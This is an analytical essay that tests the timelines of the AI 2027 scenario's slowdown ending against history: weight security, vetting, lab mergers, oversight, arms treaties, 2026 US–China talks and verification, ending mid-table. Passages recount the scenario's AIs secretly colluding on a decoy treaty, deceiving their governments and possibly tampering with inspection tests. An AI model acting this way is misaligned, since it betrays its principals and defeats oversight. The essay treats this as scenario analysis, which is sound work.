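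Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027, expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to raise the security of model weights from SL3 to SL5. He counts from early 2027, when China steals Agent-2, which puts SL5 at the end of the year. Security professionals he polled at workshops mostly agreed that SL5 would need top-priority government help and more than six months. *Security Forecast* treats the theft of ideas separately from that of weights. A model's weights take up terabytes, while a valuable research idea may fit in a kilobyte and an employee can carry it out in his head. Dean doesn't expect OpenBrain to protect its ideas at SL5 until 2028.

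His forecast follows the race ending, in which OpenBrain never takes over another company's data centres. The merger would add sites whose owners had secured them to SL3 at best. Twelve months from November 2027 is November 2028, around the election.

Other specialists think even this is fast. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Those six months come after years of preparation, because the buildings need special construction and chip makers need years to add security features. According to the draft, a laboratory can't retrofit either at short notice.

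Harris and Harris (2025) came to a similar view in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The brothers, who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They concluded that a secure national project would need a newly built data centre, and that essential parts would take years to obtain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* is less absolute, describing adding security later as harder, more expensive and sometimes impossible.

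RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that engineers could build today with proven technology. But these sites would only run finished models, with fixed software and few outside connections. OpenBrain changes its models every few weeks, so such a site would suit the released Safer-2 better than the research that produces it.

Strict security would also undo part of the merger. In the Task Force's design, anything that holds a model's weights sits in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, cut off from outside networks. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, so OpenBrain could have half of the world's compute split among dozens of separate enclaves.

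A less ambitious fix would be to make the weights slower to steal. After the Agent-2 theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so that stealing a file as large as Agent-3 would take months. Engineers could do the same at the rivals' sites in a few weeks, which might bring the weights close to SL4 by December. OpenBrain could also keep Safer-1 in its own buildings and send only experiments to the new ones, much as the Task Force's draft separates experiments from weights. This would leave its research ideas more exposed. RAND researchers point out that such ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so no company can lock them all in one place.

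SL4 for weights in December is therefore believable, but SL5 across the merged project is not. The scenario's cyberwarfare "deadlock" between the two countries would be less stable than it looks, because a top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed.

### Vetting the people

OpenBrain needs new people in two waves. In October it "quickly vets several dozen" outside alignment researchers. In December hundreds more join to work on Safer-2, in addition to the staff who come over from the five rivals.

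OpenBrain's own staff have needed security clearances since May 2027. In 2024 and 2025, the Defense Department's normal process for granting Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months on average, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. At that pace, a researcher who applied in October 2027 would start work in June 2028, after Safer-4 has been built.

However, a 1995 executive order lets agencies give people temporary access in exceptional circumstances while the investigation continues. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer in July 1943, months after Oppenheimer had started directing the laboratory at Los Alamos. For a few dozen well-known researchers, investigators could check records and interview references in a week or two. The October vetting is plausible if the White House asks for it and OpenBrain accepts that some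 checks will finish later.

Clearing hundreds of people is harder, partly because of citizenship requirements. The same 1995 order reserves full clearances for American citizens, with narrow exceptions. Harris and Harris found that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Many of the rivals' best people might therefore be unable to join at all, and the same rule would apply to some of OpenBrain's alignment recruits.

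The merger also conflicts with OpenBrain's security plan. Dean expects the company to cut the number of employees who know its most important recent ideas from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200, and then to around 100 by the end of 2027. He estimates that up to 1% of such employees pass secrets to China. At that rate, if 500 newcomers got the same access, up to five of them would pass secrets. Temporary clearances would make these leakers harder to find.

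### Joining laboratories that used to compete

Staff can change employers quickly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI company, and announced it in a single day. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within three days to follow him to Microsoft. Researchers who trust their leaders will often move with them, which makes the scenario's merger more plausible, because the rivals' chief executives join OpenBrain too.

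Getting merged teams to work together takes longer. Google announced the merger of its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, on 20 April 2023. The two laboratories already had the same owner, and no court or security agency stood in the way. The combined laboratory released its first major model, Gemini, on 6 December, seven and a half months later. Google was still moving other model-building teams into it in April 2024.

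OpenBrain would have to absorb parts of five companies with different code, habits and opinions about safety, and their staff would have just lost their own projects. Few of these staff would be productive by December. That matters less in the scenario because AIs do most of the research by then. OpenBrain needs the rivals' engineers mainly to keep their data centres running, which they can do from their current offices.

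The alignment researchers are the exception because they do have to be useful within weeks. AI 2027 credits them with the wide range of ideas behind Safer-2. Most would not know OpenBrain's tools, but Safer-1 could write the code, and the researchers could run dozens of separate research agendas without merging into one team.

### What the Oversight Committee controls

By the end of November the Oversight Committee has 10 to 20 members. Under its rules, all of them must approve any change to the Spec, and an order the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any single project leader. The rules also forbid the AIs to help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval.

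Lawyers could write those rules in a week, but a rule in the Spec has no effect until a model follows it, and no model does so reliably before Safer-2 arrives in January. Until then the committee has to rely on Safer-1's readable reasoning.

Oversight also relies on logs that let all committee members, their staff and their AI assistants see every interaction that anyone has with the models, apart from private consumer data. The aim is to stop one member from secretly using a superintelligence against the others. Giving them access to records that OpenBrain already keeps should take days or weeks. But people can't follow hundreds of thousands of AI copies working at many times human speed, so they would depend on AI assistants to tell them what was important.

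Shared logs also make security harder. If each of 20 members had five aides, 120 people could read everything the project does, more than the roughly 100 employees Dean would trust with its secrets by the end of the year.

The committee is slow by design because any of its 20 members can block a change to the Spec. Several of them have recently lost a company or hope to gain one. When the researchers need to correct a mistake in the Spec in December, they could wait weeks for approval.

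*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger oversight by a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. It also calls for internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and for rules that let either engineers or leaders call an emergency pause. One example it draws on is CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

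A board like hers would have to wait for Congress, while AI 2027's committee needs only the amended defence contract.

### How long earlier governments needed

The United States has set up a powerful new body in response to an alarm several times. The Atomic Energy Commission is the closest parallel, because it took over a secret technical project that was already running. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima and after a long argument over military control. He named the five commissioners at the end of October. At the start of January 1947 the commission took charge of the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and more than 40,000 workers, most of whom worked for contractors. The Senate did not confirm the commissioners until April.

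After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in ten weeks. The TSA took over responsibility for airport screening in February 2002, at first using the same private contractors. It took until 19 November, the legal deadline, to put federal screeners in nearly all commercial airports.

President George W. Bush opened a White House Office of Homeland Security by executive order on 8 October 2001, 27 days after the 11 September attacks. It could coordinate agencies but had little power to command them. A law of 25 November 2002 created the Department of Homeland Security, which had that power and absorbed most of its 22 agencies on 1 March 2003. Government auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes that year and kept parts of it there for well over a decade.

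| Body | Alarm to law or order | Law or order to formal control |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 360 days | 153 days |
| Transportation Security Administration | 69 days | 90 days |
| Office of Homeland Security | 27 days | None, as it controlled no agencies |
| Department of Homeland Security | 440 days | 96 days |
| Oversight Committee in AI 2027 | Under a month | Immediate |

The order creating the Oversight Committee comes as quickly as the one creating the Office of Homeland Security, which also needed only the president. But the Committee takes control immediately, while every comparison body that ran operations took at least three months to assume formal control, with a law behind it.

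The comparison is a little unfair because the older bodies had to take in tens of thousands of employees, while the committee starts with one company whose managers stay in place. Truman's commission kept the contractors working through the handover, and OpenBrain could keep working too. But the November expansion brings in five more companies and at least some of their staff, which makes the three-month figure more relevant. A committee that had formal authority in November would probably gain real control of the merged project around February, when the president is already deciding whether to outrace China.

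### Whether one national project is faster

Some analysts want the government to gather the best AI research in a single project, partly because they think it would be faster. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A single project can use all its chips on the best idea instead of repeating the same experiments in six companies. It can also get the state's help with security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires isolated sites and counterintelligence support that private companies can't provide on their own, and that each extra layer of protection costs a company more while most of the benefit goes to the public.

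Moving everyone into one project would slow work at first, and in AI 2027 the merger comes when AI is already speeding up research. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of progress by 20, so a month in which the researchers mostly moved data and filled in forms would lose 20 months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain could reduce the loss by continuing its own work during the merger, but it would need its best engineers to connect the new sites.

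Harris and Harris support stronger government involvement but would start long before the emergency. They expect officials to recognise the need for a national project suddenly, then wish they had more time to work out how to run it. Their timetable had construction beginning in 2025. The plan in AI 2027 comes two years later, in August 2027, and prepares more for seizing compute than for using it. If officials spent those three months writing standard leases, adapting OpenBrain's software to other chips and clearing a list of outside researchers, the December date would be much easier to meet. The rivals would probably notice the work on their chips, and some might object before the president was ready to offer them anything.

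Concentration also causes delays. DeepCent works from one protected site, which raises its security sooner, but an attack there could damage the whole Chinese effort. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that American cyberattacks, and the precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25%. Its staff have to test data many times for sabotage and install extra checks. OpenBrain's many sites are harder to guard but also harder to disable. It loses less time to attacks than DeepCent does, though the merger would give China several poorly protected new sites to attack.

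## Reaching an agreement between the United States and China

The merger that protects OpenBrain's lead also alarms Beijing. In December 2027 the two countries' best models are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. Chinese scientists could once make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas, but AIs now do the research in both countries, so the country with more chips in effect has more researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that China, which was already preparing to invade Taiwan, wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one.

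The December talks achieve nothing, but both governments have accepted a treaty by July 2028. Two superintelligent AIs negotiated it, so those seven months are a poor guide to how fast people could negotiate one. Earlier arms agreements and the real US–China talks of 2026 are better guides.

### Why the December 2027 talks fail

The diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, halting AI development, merging their research, and setting up a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Engineers in both countries think they could check that the other side was complying, but the politicians aren't convinced, and neither government wants to look as if it has given in. The two sides end up doing nothing, and Washington tightens its export controls.

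The threat of war probably makes a deal harder. A president who stopped American research while China was preparing to invade Taiwan would appear to have given in to blackmail, and a Chinese leader who agreed to a freeze while China had a tenth of the world's compute would appear to have accepted second place.

In one respect, though, December is the easiest month for a deal, because the two countries' models are equally capable and a freeze on capability would leave neither country ahead. OpenBrain's extra compute puts Safer-3 ahead of DeepCent-1 by February, so both countries can expect the terms to shift in America's favor if they wait.

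In February, Safer-3 sets out three strategies for the president. One is a compromise that would give each side most of what it wants and more time to manage the arrival of superintelligence. He chooses to race, partly on the reasoning that China may not go to war and that, if it does, the two sides can probably strike a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. This assumes diplomats can reach an agreement in days or weeks during a war.

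### How the AIs reach a deal in July 2028

By the June summit, AIs are steering both delegations. Some of the Americans wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, and the Chinese have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. When Beijing refuses to hand over DeepCent-2 for inspection, the Americans offer a set of tests that the Chinese can run in their own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, since it could have tampered with the results. The talks make no progress after that.

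In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain at China's expense. It would even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet in return for a few percent more of the resources in space. The AIs quickly settle their real bargain and write the decoy treaty to go with it. Both governments accept the decoy because their AIs persuade them that each side can check the other's compliance, because they are worried about the speed of progress, and because the public wants a deal.

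Superior bargaining skill explains only part of this speed, because one of the negotiators had also secretly stopped representing its country. China's leaders never see the real bargain, which favours the United States, so their signature doesn't show that they would accept such terms. They do accept the decoy, which supposedly gives both countries almost everything they want. If a treaty like that was possible, human negotiators might have found it in December. But AI 2027 describes only how the treaty is enforced, not what each country gives up, which is where human negotiators would get stuck.

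### What human diplomats could copy

Diplomats already make deniable offers. During the first strategic arms talks, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while the official delegations met elsewhere. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman before their governments acknowledged the talks. A private channel would help with the political problem of December, because neither leader would have to defend a concession in public until the other side had matched it.

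The public treaty with a secret one inside it also has a precedent. On 27 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow kept this quiet. Publicly, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba and the United States agreed not to invade the island. Both leaders knew the whole deal, whereas in AI 2027 one government is deceived about what it is agreeing to. A concession would also be harder to keep secret in 2028, because every member of the Oversight Committee can read the logs of what anyone asks the AIs.

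Diplomats could also copy the way the scenario's treaty starts. The two countries replace their chips in step, so neither gains by backing out halfway, and the agreement can begin to work before they have found every chip. How they would check each other's progress is a technical matter, but arms control has long used small, matched steps.

The tests offered in June are also worth copying, because they let one country examine the other's model without taking possession of it. They would have to happen earlier, because by June 2028 DeepCent-2 guards the computers on which the tests run. The previous December, DeepCent-2 doesn't exist yet, and DeepCent-1 doesn't arrive until January.

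People have no equivalent of Consensus-1, the AI that both countries are to run and that must put enforcing the treaty above any later orders from its owners. A human government can always leave an agreement, and the next president may want to.

### How long earlier agreements took

The quickest arms agreements either followed years of preparation or avoided the most difficult subject. Several did both.

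| Agreement | Earlier groundwork | Final talks | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 11 months from a senator's proposal | 86 days | Total numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| Cuban missile settlement, 1962 | None on these missiles | 13 days | A signed treaty and inspectors in Cuba |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Almost 5 years of talks | Under 2 weeks | Underground tests |
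| SALT I, 1972 | Almost 3 years from the first American proposal | 2½ years | Multiple warheads and bombers |
| Reciprocal nuclear cuts, 1991 | 9 years of talks on a separate treaty, signed that July | 8 days between two speeches | Any means of checking, and any binding text |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 16 months from the first secret meeting to an interim deal | 20 months | Ballistic missiles |
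| Treaty in AI 2027 | Earlier work on verification | 7 months from the first talks | The AIs' real bargain, which Beijing never sees |

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington naval conference in November 1921 by naming the battleships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap, including 30 American ones. This precise offer, which asked the most of his own country, saved weeks of preliminaries. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage. The countries needed no inspectors to check the battleship limits because a battleship cannot be hidden for long. The delegates could not agree on total limits for smaller warships, and the navies went on to compete in building cruisers instead.

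The Cuban settlement is the fastest case that began with an emergency, as the slowdown ending does. President Kennedy saw photographs of the missile sites on 16 October 1962, and Nikita Khrushchev announced their removal on 28 October. But the two men were settling a narrow question about certain weapons in one place. They left the details for later, and the Americans didn't lift their naval blockade until 20 November, after the Soviet Union also agreed to withdraw its bombers.

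That crisis also pushed forward the test ban. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since October 1958, but could not agree on how many inspections each side should allow on its territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the treaty, and those tests continued for decades. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside. The Moscow talks started from a Western draft from the previous August and lasted from 15 to 25 July.

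Negotiators could not set the hard part aside so easily in SALT I, the first agreement to limit the long-range nuclear missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. Talks opened in November 1969, more than a year late because the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not stop either side from putting several warheads on each missile, which both then did.

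The 1991 cuts involved hardly any negotiation. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, President George H. W. Bush feared for the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and from surface ships, and asked Moscow to respond in kind. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October. In July 1992 Bush reported that the American withdrawal was complete. Neither side had the right to check the other's cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its own.

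The Iran deal is the closest precedent for a verified AI agreement, because it limited a civilian technology with military uses and let inspectors check declared sites. Under an interim agreement reached in November 2013, Iran paused some of its nuclear work in exchange for limited sanctions relief. That gave negotiators time to write the full text, though they still missed two deadlines. The full deal's limits took effect in January 2016, and the United States left the deal in May 2018.

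If both leaders wanted to slow down in December 2027, they could follow the example of Bush and Gorbachev and announce matching pauses within a couple of weeks. A short treaty covering only what each country could see from outside would plausibly take three or four months if officials had a draft ready. A full agreement with inspections, shared limits and rules for disputes would take longer. The final talks on the Iran deal took 20 months, and SALT I took two and a half years even without inspectors. Talks of similar length starting in December 2027 would end between August 2029 and the middle of 2030. July 2028 is therefore a plausible date for signing a narrow treaty, but probably much too early for a full one.

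The American approval process can add a few months. The Senate must approve a formal treaty by two thirds of those voting. It approved the test ban seven weeks after the signing, and the treaty entered into force in October 1963. A president can avoid the wait by making a political commitment, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but a successor can then withdraw just as easily. This would matter in 2028, when the country elects a new president four months after the deal. A 1961 law also bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether data centres count as armaments.

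### Where the two governments stand in 2026

An agreement on AI could build on earlier talks between the two countries. R. David Edelman, whom Ryan Hass interviews in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, where Americans and Chinese outside government can explore ideas without committing anyone. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

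Xi and Donald Trump met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The governments' accounts of that summit also differed on other matters. The White House claimed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements didn't confirm it, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

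Xi's September visit to Washington produced more. Shortly before it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although they had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi called for keeping AI under human control at all times. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was going further in private diplomacy than in public.

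Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, in texts that are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

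A more serious gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. On 12 November the two countries were still developing the channel and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

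The two governments agreed on the channel in less than a week, but it was still unfinished seven weeks later. That isn't slow by historical standards. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement almost eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and began using the hotline two months later, in August 1963. But a warning channel has to exist before the emergency. If Washington and Beijing finish theirs before October 2027, when news of Agent-4 leaks in the scenario, a Chinese official could at least use it to ask what had happened.

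Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention guardrails. It reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, and it includes no remarks by Trump on AI. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

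American officials added that both leaders want people involved in any military decision made with AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The meeting produced no joint text on AI.

The US administration is also wary of where such talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A verified slowdown would need some body or procedure to settle disputes, and the administration would probably resist anything resembling an international regulator. It might accept a bilateral arrangement more easily.

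The heads of the leading American laboratories have asked for more. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a worldwide alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alerts. They have not agreed on any limit on AI that the alerts could help protect, so in December 2027 their diplomats would have to start with much less already settled than the test-ban negotiators had in Moscow.

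### Bargaining over the American lead

Any limit on AI has to start from some distribution of power, and the two countries disagree about which is fair. Suppose that in December 2027 both agreed to switch off half of their chips. OpenBrain would keep 25% of the world's original compute and China 5%, so the fivefold gap would remain, and China would lose its chance to close it. If they agreed on equal amounts of compute, OpenBrain would have to switch off 80% of its chips while China kept all of its own. They would also argue over the 20% of compute that other American companies hold.

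In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman grants that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that a shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who gets access to advanced research, who sets the limits or who inspects facilities linked to the military. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". The concessions that would persuade China, such as sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal. In his view, better inspection wouldn't help, because it can show whether a country is keeping its promises but can't make those promises acceptable.

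Earlier negotiators sometimes got rivals to accept unequal terms when the side that accepted less in one area gained something in another. Japan accepted a smaller share of battleships in 1922 partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build up their bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller fleet safer for Japan. In SALT I the Soviet Union kept more missile launchers, while the United States kept its advantage in warheads and bombers.

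Both arrangements met with objections. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. The US Senate approved the SALT I missile freeze only with an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union. An American senator in 2028 could make the same demand about compute, though the United States would be giving up a large lead rather than accepting a modest deficit, as it did in SALT I.

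The two governments have many issues besides AI to bargain over. China most wants looser chip controls, but it also cares about tariffs and Taiwan. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), published in May by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued that Beijing was trying to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Xinhua reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. BigGo Finance reported that the same talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions.

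Relaxing chip controls would be the most natural American concession in return for a Chinese promise to slow down, but also the most awkward, because more chips would let China catch up faster if the deal collapsed. The American government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance, and it does the same in AI 2027 when the December talks fail.

A limit on model capability would avoid some of the arithmetic. OpenBrain and DeepCent are level in December 2027, so neither would lose its position under a shared ceiling, and OpenBrain could use its spare chips to serve customers. The countries would still have to agree on tests, and the Americans would have to give up the advantage they expect to gain in the next few months. If the president believes that the winner of the race will dominate the world, that advantage is larger than anything the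 naval powers gave up in 1922.

Other governments would also want a say. Friedman names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union, which have chip factories, equipment makers or markets that a deal would depend on. He expects them to bargain over exemptions, access and security guarantees. AI 2027 covers their part in the treaty only through the conversion of chip factories in August 2028. Human negotiators could sign a two-country pause without these governments, but they would need Taiwan's cooperation to control the supply of new chips.

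### Whether Washington would pause and Beijing would agree

JD Vance had read AI 2027 when Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, asked him in May 2025 whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might carry on, and that Americans would then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

That worry is a stronger objection to the October vote than to a treaty. In October OpenBrain slows down alone, with DeepCent two months behind. A verified agreement would remove the danger Vance described, if he trusted the checks. His answer leaves room for a deal, but he would have to believe both that the AI was dangerous and that China had really stopped. In AI 2027, American officials in December can't bring themselves to believe that China has really stopped.

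The AI Futures Project has since tried to explain why China would agree. In Plan A, the plan described in its *AI 2040*, the United States proposes joint regulation of AI and China accepts. The project let America behave unusually wisely but required every other country to act in its own interest. Scott Alexander summarises the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), while noting that he speaks only for himself. Chinese leaders would share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps endangering everyone. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave them better off. The terms would not depend on goodwill, because each side would assume the other was trying to cheat.

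The argument about a tie fits the public record fairly well. Xi has asked for more cooperation on AI safety than Trump has, as one would expect of the country that is behind. It also fits AI 2027, where China makes the overtures in August 2027 and wants the slowdown in December. But a deal that helps China by ending the race would hurt the United States, so the same reasoning makes American agreement less likely. Plan A answers that a series of frightening incidents would persuade Washington that it can't control AI while the race continues. The leak about Agent-4 in AI 2027 is that sort of incident, but it leads to an American slowdown without a deal with China.

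Friedman objects that the project treats Chinese reluctance as ignorance that better information would correct. He thinks Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. The Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and Friedman considers the Chinese state good at building infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. This objection applies most strongly to a full inspection regime and much less to a matched pause like the one in 1991, which would not require either government to admit inspectors.

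According to Friedman, the project puts the chance that Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%, and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Those odds apply to a global regime meant to last for more than a decade, a far larger undertaking than a pause to get through 2028.

A country that is ahead in an arms race has sometimes chosen to stop. In 1921 the United States could have outbuilt Britain and Japan, but Congress didn't want to pay for the ships. By March 2028 most American voters in AI 2027 want AI development to stop, and the vice president campaigns on having restrained OpenBrain. A president who chose to compromise in February would have had public support. At the pace of the Washington conference, his diplomats could have signed a limited treaty by the middle of May, two months before the AIs produced their treaty.

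## Checking that both sides comply

A treaty would be of little use to either government if the other could keep building AI in secret. The engineers and politicians who disagree in the scenario's December 2027 about whether compliance can be checked are each right about a different kind of treaty. Inspectors could confirm within weeks that a data centre has stopped working, as one kind would require. The other kind would let data centres keep running under limits, and nobody in 2026 can reliably confirm that a running data centre is doing only what a treaty allows. Published estimates put that ability one to five years away.

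### The scenario's four options

Kokotajlo and colleagues list four ways the two countries could check on each other: spying, switching off chips under inspection, fitting chips with monitoring devices, and questioning officials with AI lie detectors.

Countries can spy on each other without permission, and already do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what a country can learn from outside. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, such as cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of a large data centre even if its owner has disguised the building. Electricity records give a rough idea of how much computing a site does. Customs and bank records help show where chips go, and employees sometimes disclose information.

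These methods can show that a large site exists and is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A country could also avoid detection by building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, putting the data centre inside a power station, or buying chips through shell companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider spying the easiest of the four options to defeat, because a country could train a model on a hidden cluster and tell very few people.

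A total shutdown of AI chips is the easiest agreement to check. Inspectors visit each data centre and confirm that the hardware is off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. An idle data centre cools down and stops drawing power, so each country could see much of the shutdown from space before its inspectors arrived.

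A shutdown also suits the situation in 2028, when DeepCent-2 has been running security at Chinese data centres and might falsify anything their computers report. An inspector can see that a power cable is disconnected without trusting any software. But a shutdown is extremely expensive, and it doesn't cover chips that a country never declared.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let the chips keep working. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other, and devices attached to the chips would let the other side monitor their work. Some of the parts exist, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes two of them. According to the talk, "platform attestation" lets outsiders confirm that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. "Confidential computing" runs a program inside a sealed part of the chip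 and lets outsiders confirm which program it is. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a determined government.

The scenario's AIs therefore propose enclosing the chip and the monitoring device in a secure box. They think this would work if each side helped design the boxes, watched the other install them, and regularly sent inspectors to check for tampering. The boxes would allow monitoring of registered chips but not unregistered ones.

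Location tracking is a simpler hardware mechanism. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The timing shows only roughly where the chip is, and a thief who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

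The tracking hardware that Washington orders in December 2027 would help it enforce its export controls, but Beijing would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had designed.

The fourth option is to ask officials whether their country is cheating and have an AI judge the answers. This could in principle reveal a secret project anywhere, without anyone finding the chips. But it would miss a project the officials didn't know about, and a government that planned to cheat could keep its negotiators ignorant. A detector that wrongly accused one honest person in 20 would also accuse about 50 people in an honest ministry of 1,000.

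Both sides would also have to trust whoever built the detector. Kokotajlo and his co-authors point out that China wouldn't believe an American device and that DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. They add that politicians don't want lie detectors to become common. Ordinary interviews and whistleblower protections could begin much sooner, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective.

| Option | What it can show | What it misses | Earliest start |
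|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Large sites, their power use and chip shipments | What the chips compute; small or well-hidden sites | Already running |
| Switching chips off under inspection | That declared chips are idle | Undeclared chips | Weeks |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | What declared chips compute, or roughly where they are | Undeclared chips; successful tampering | One to five years |
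| AI lie detection | Whether a person believes the treaty is being kept | Projects hidden from that person | No reliable estimate |

### How ready the tools are

Researchers give very different dates for the third option, partly because they are estimating different things.

| Who estimates | What they estimate | Time needed |
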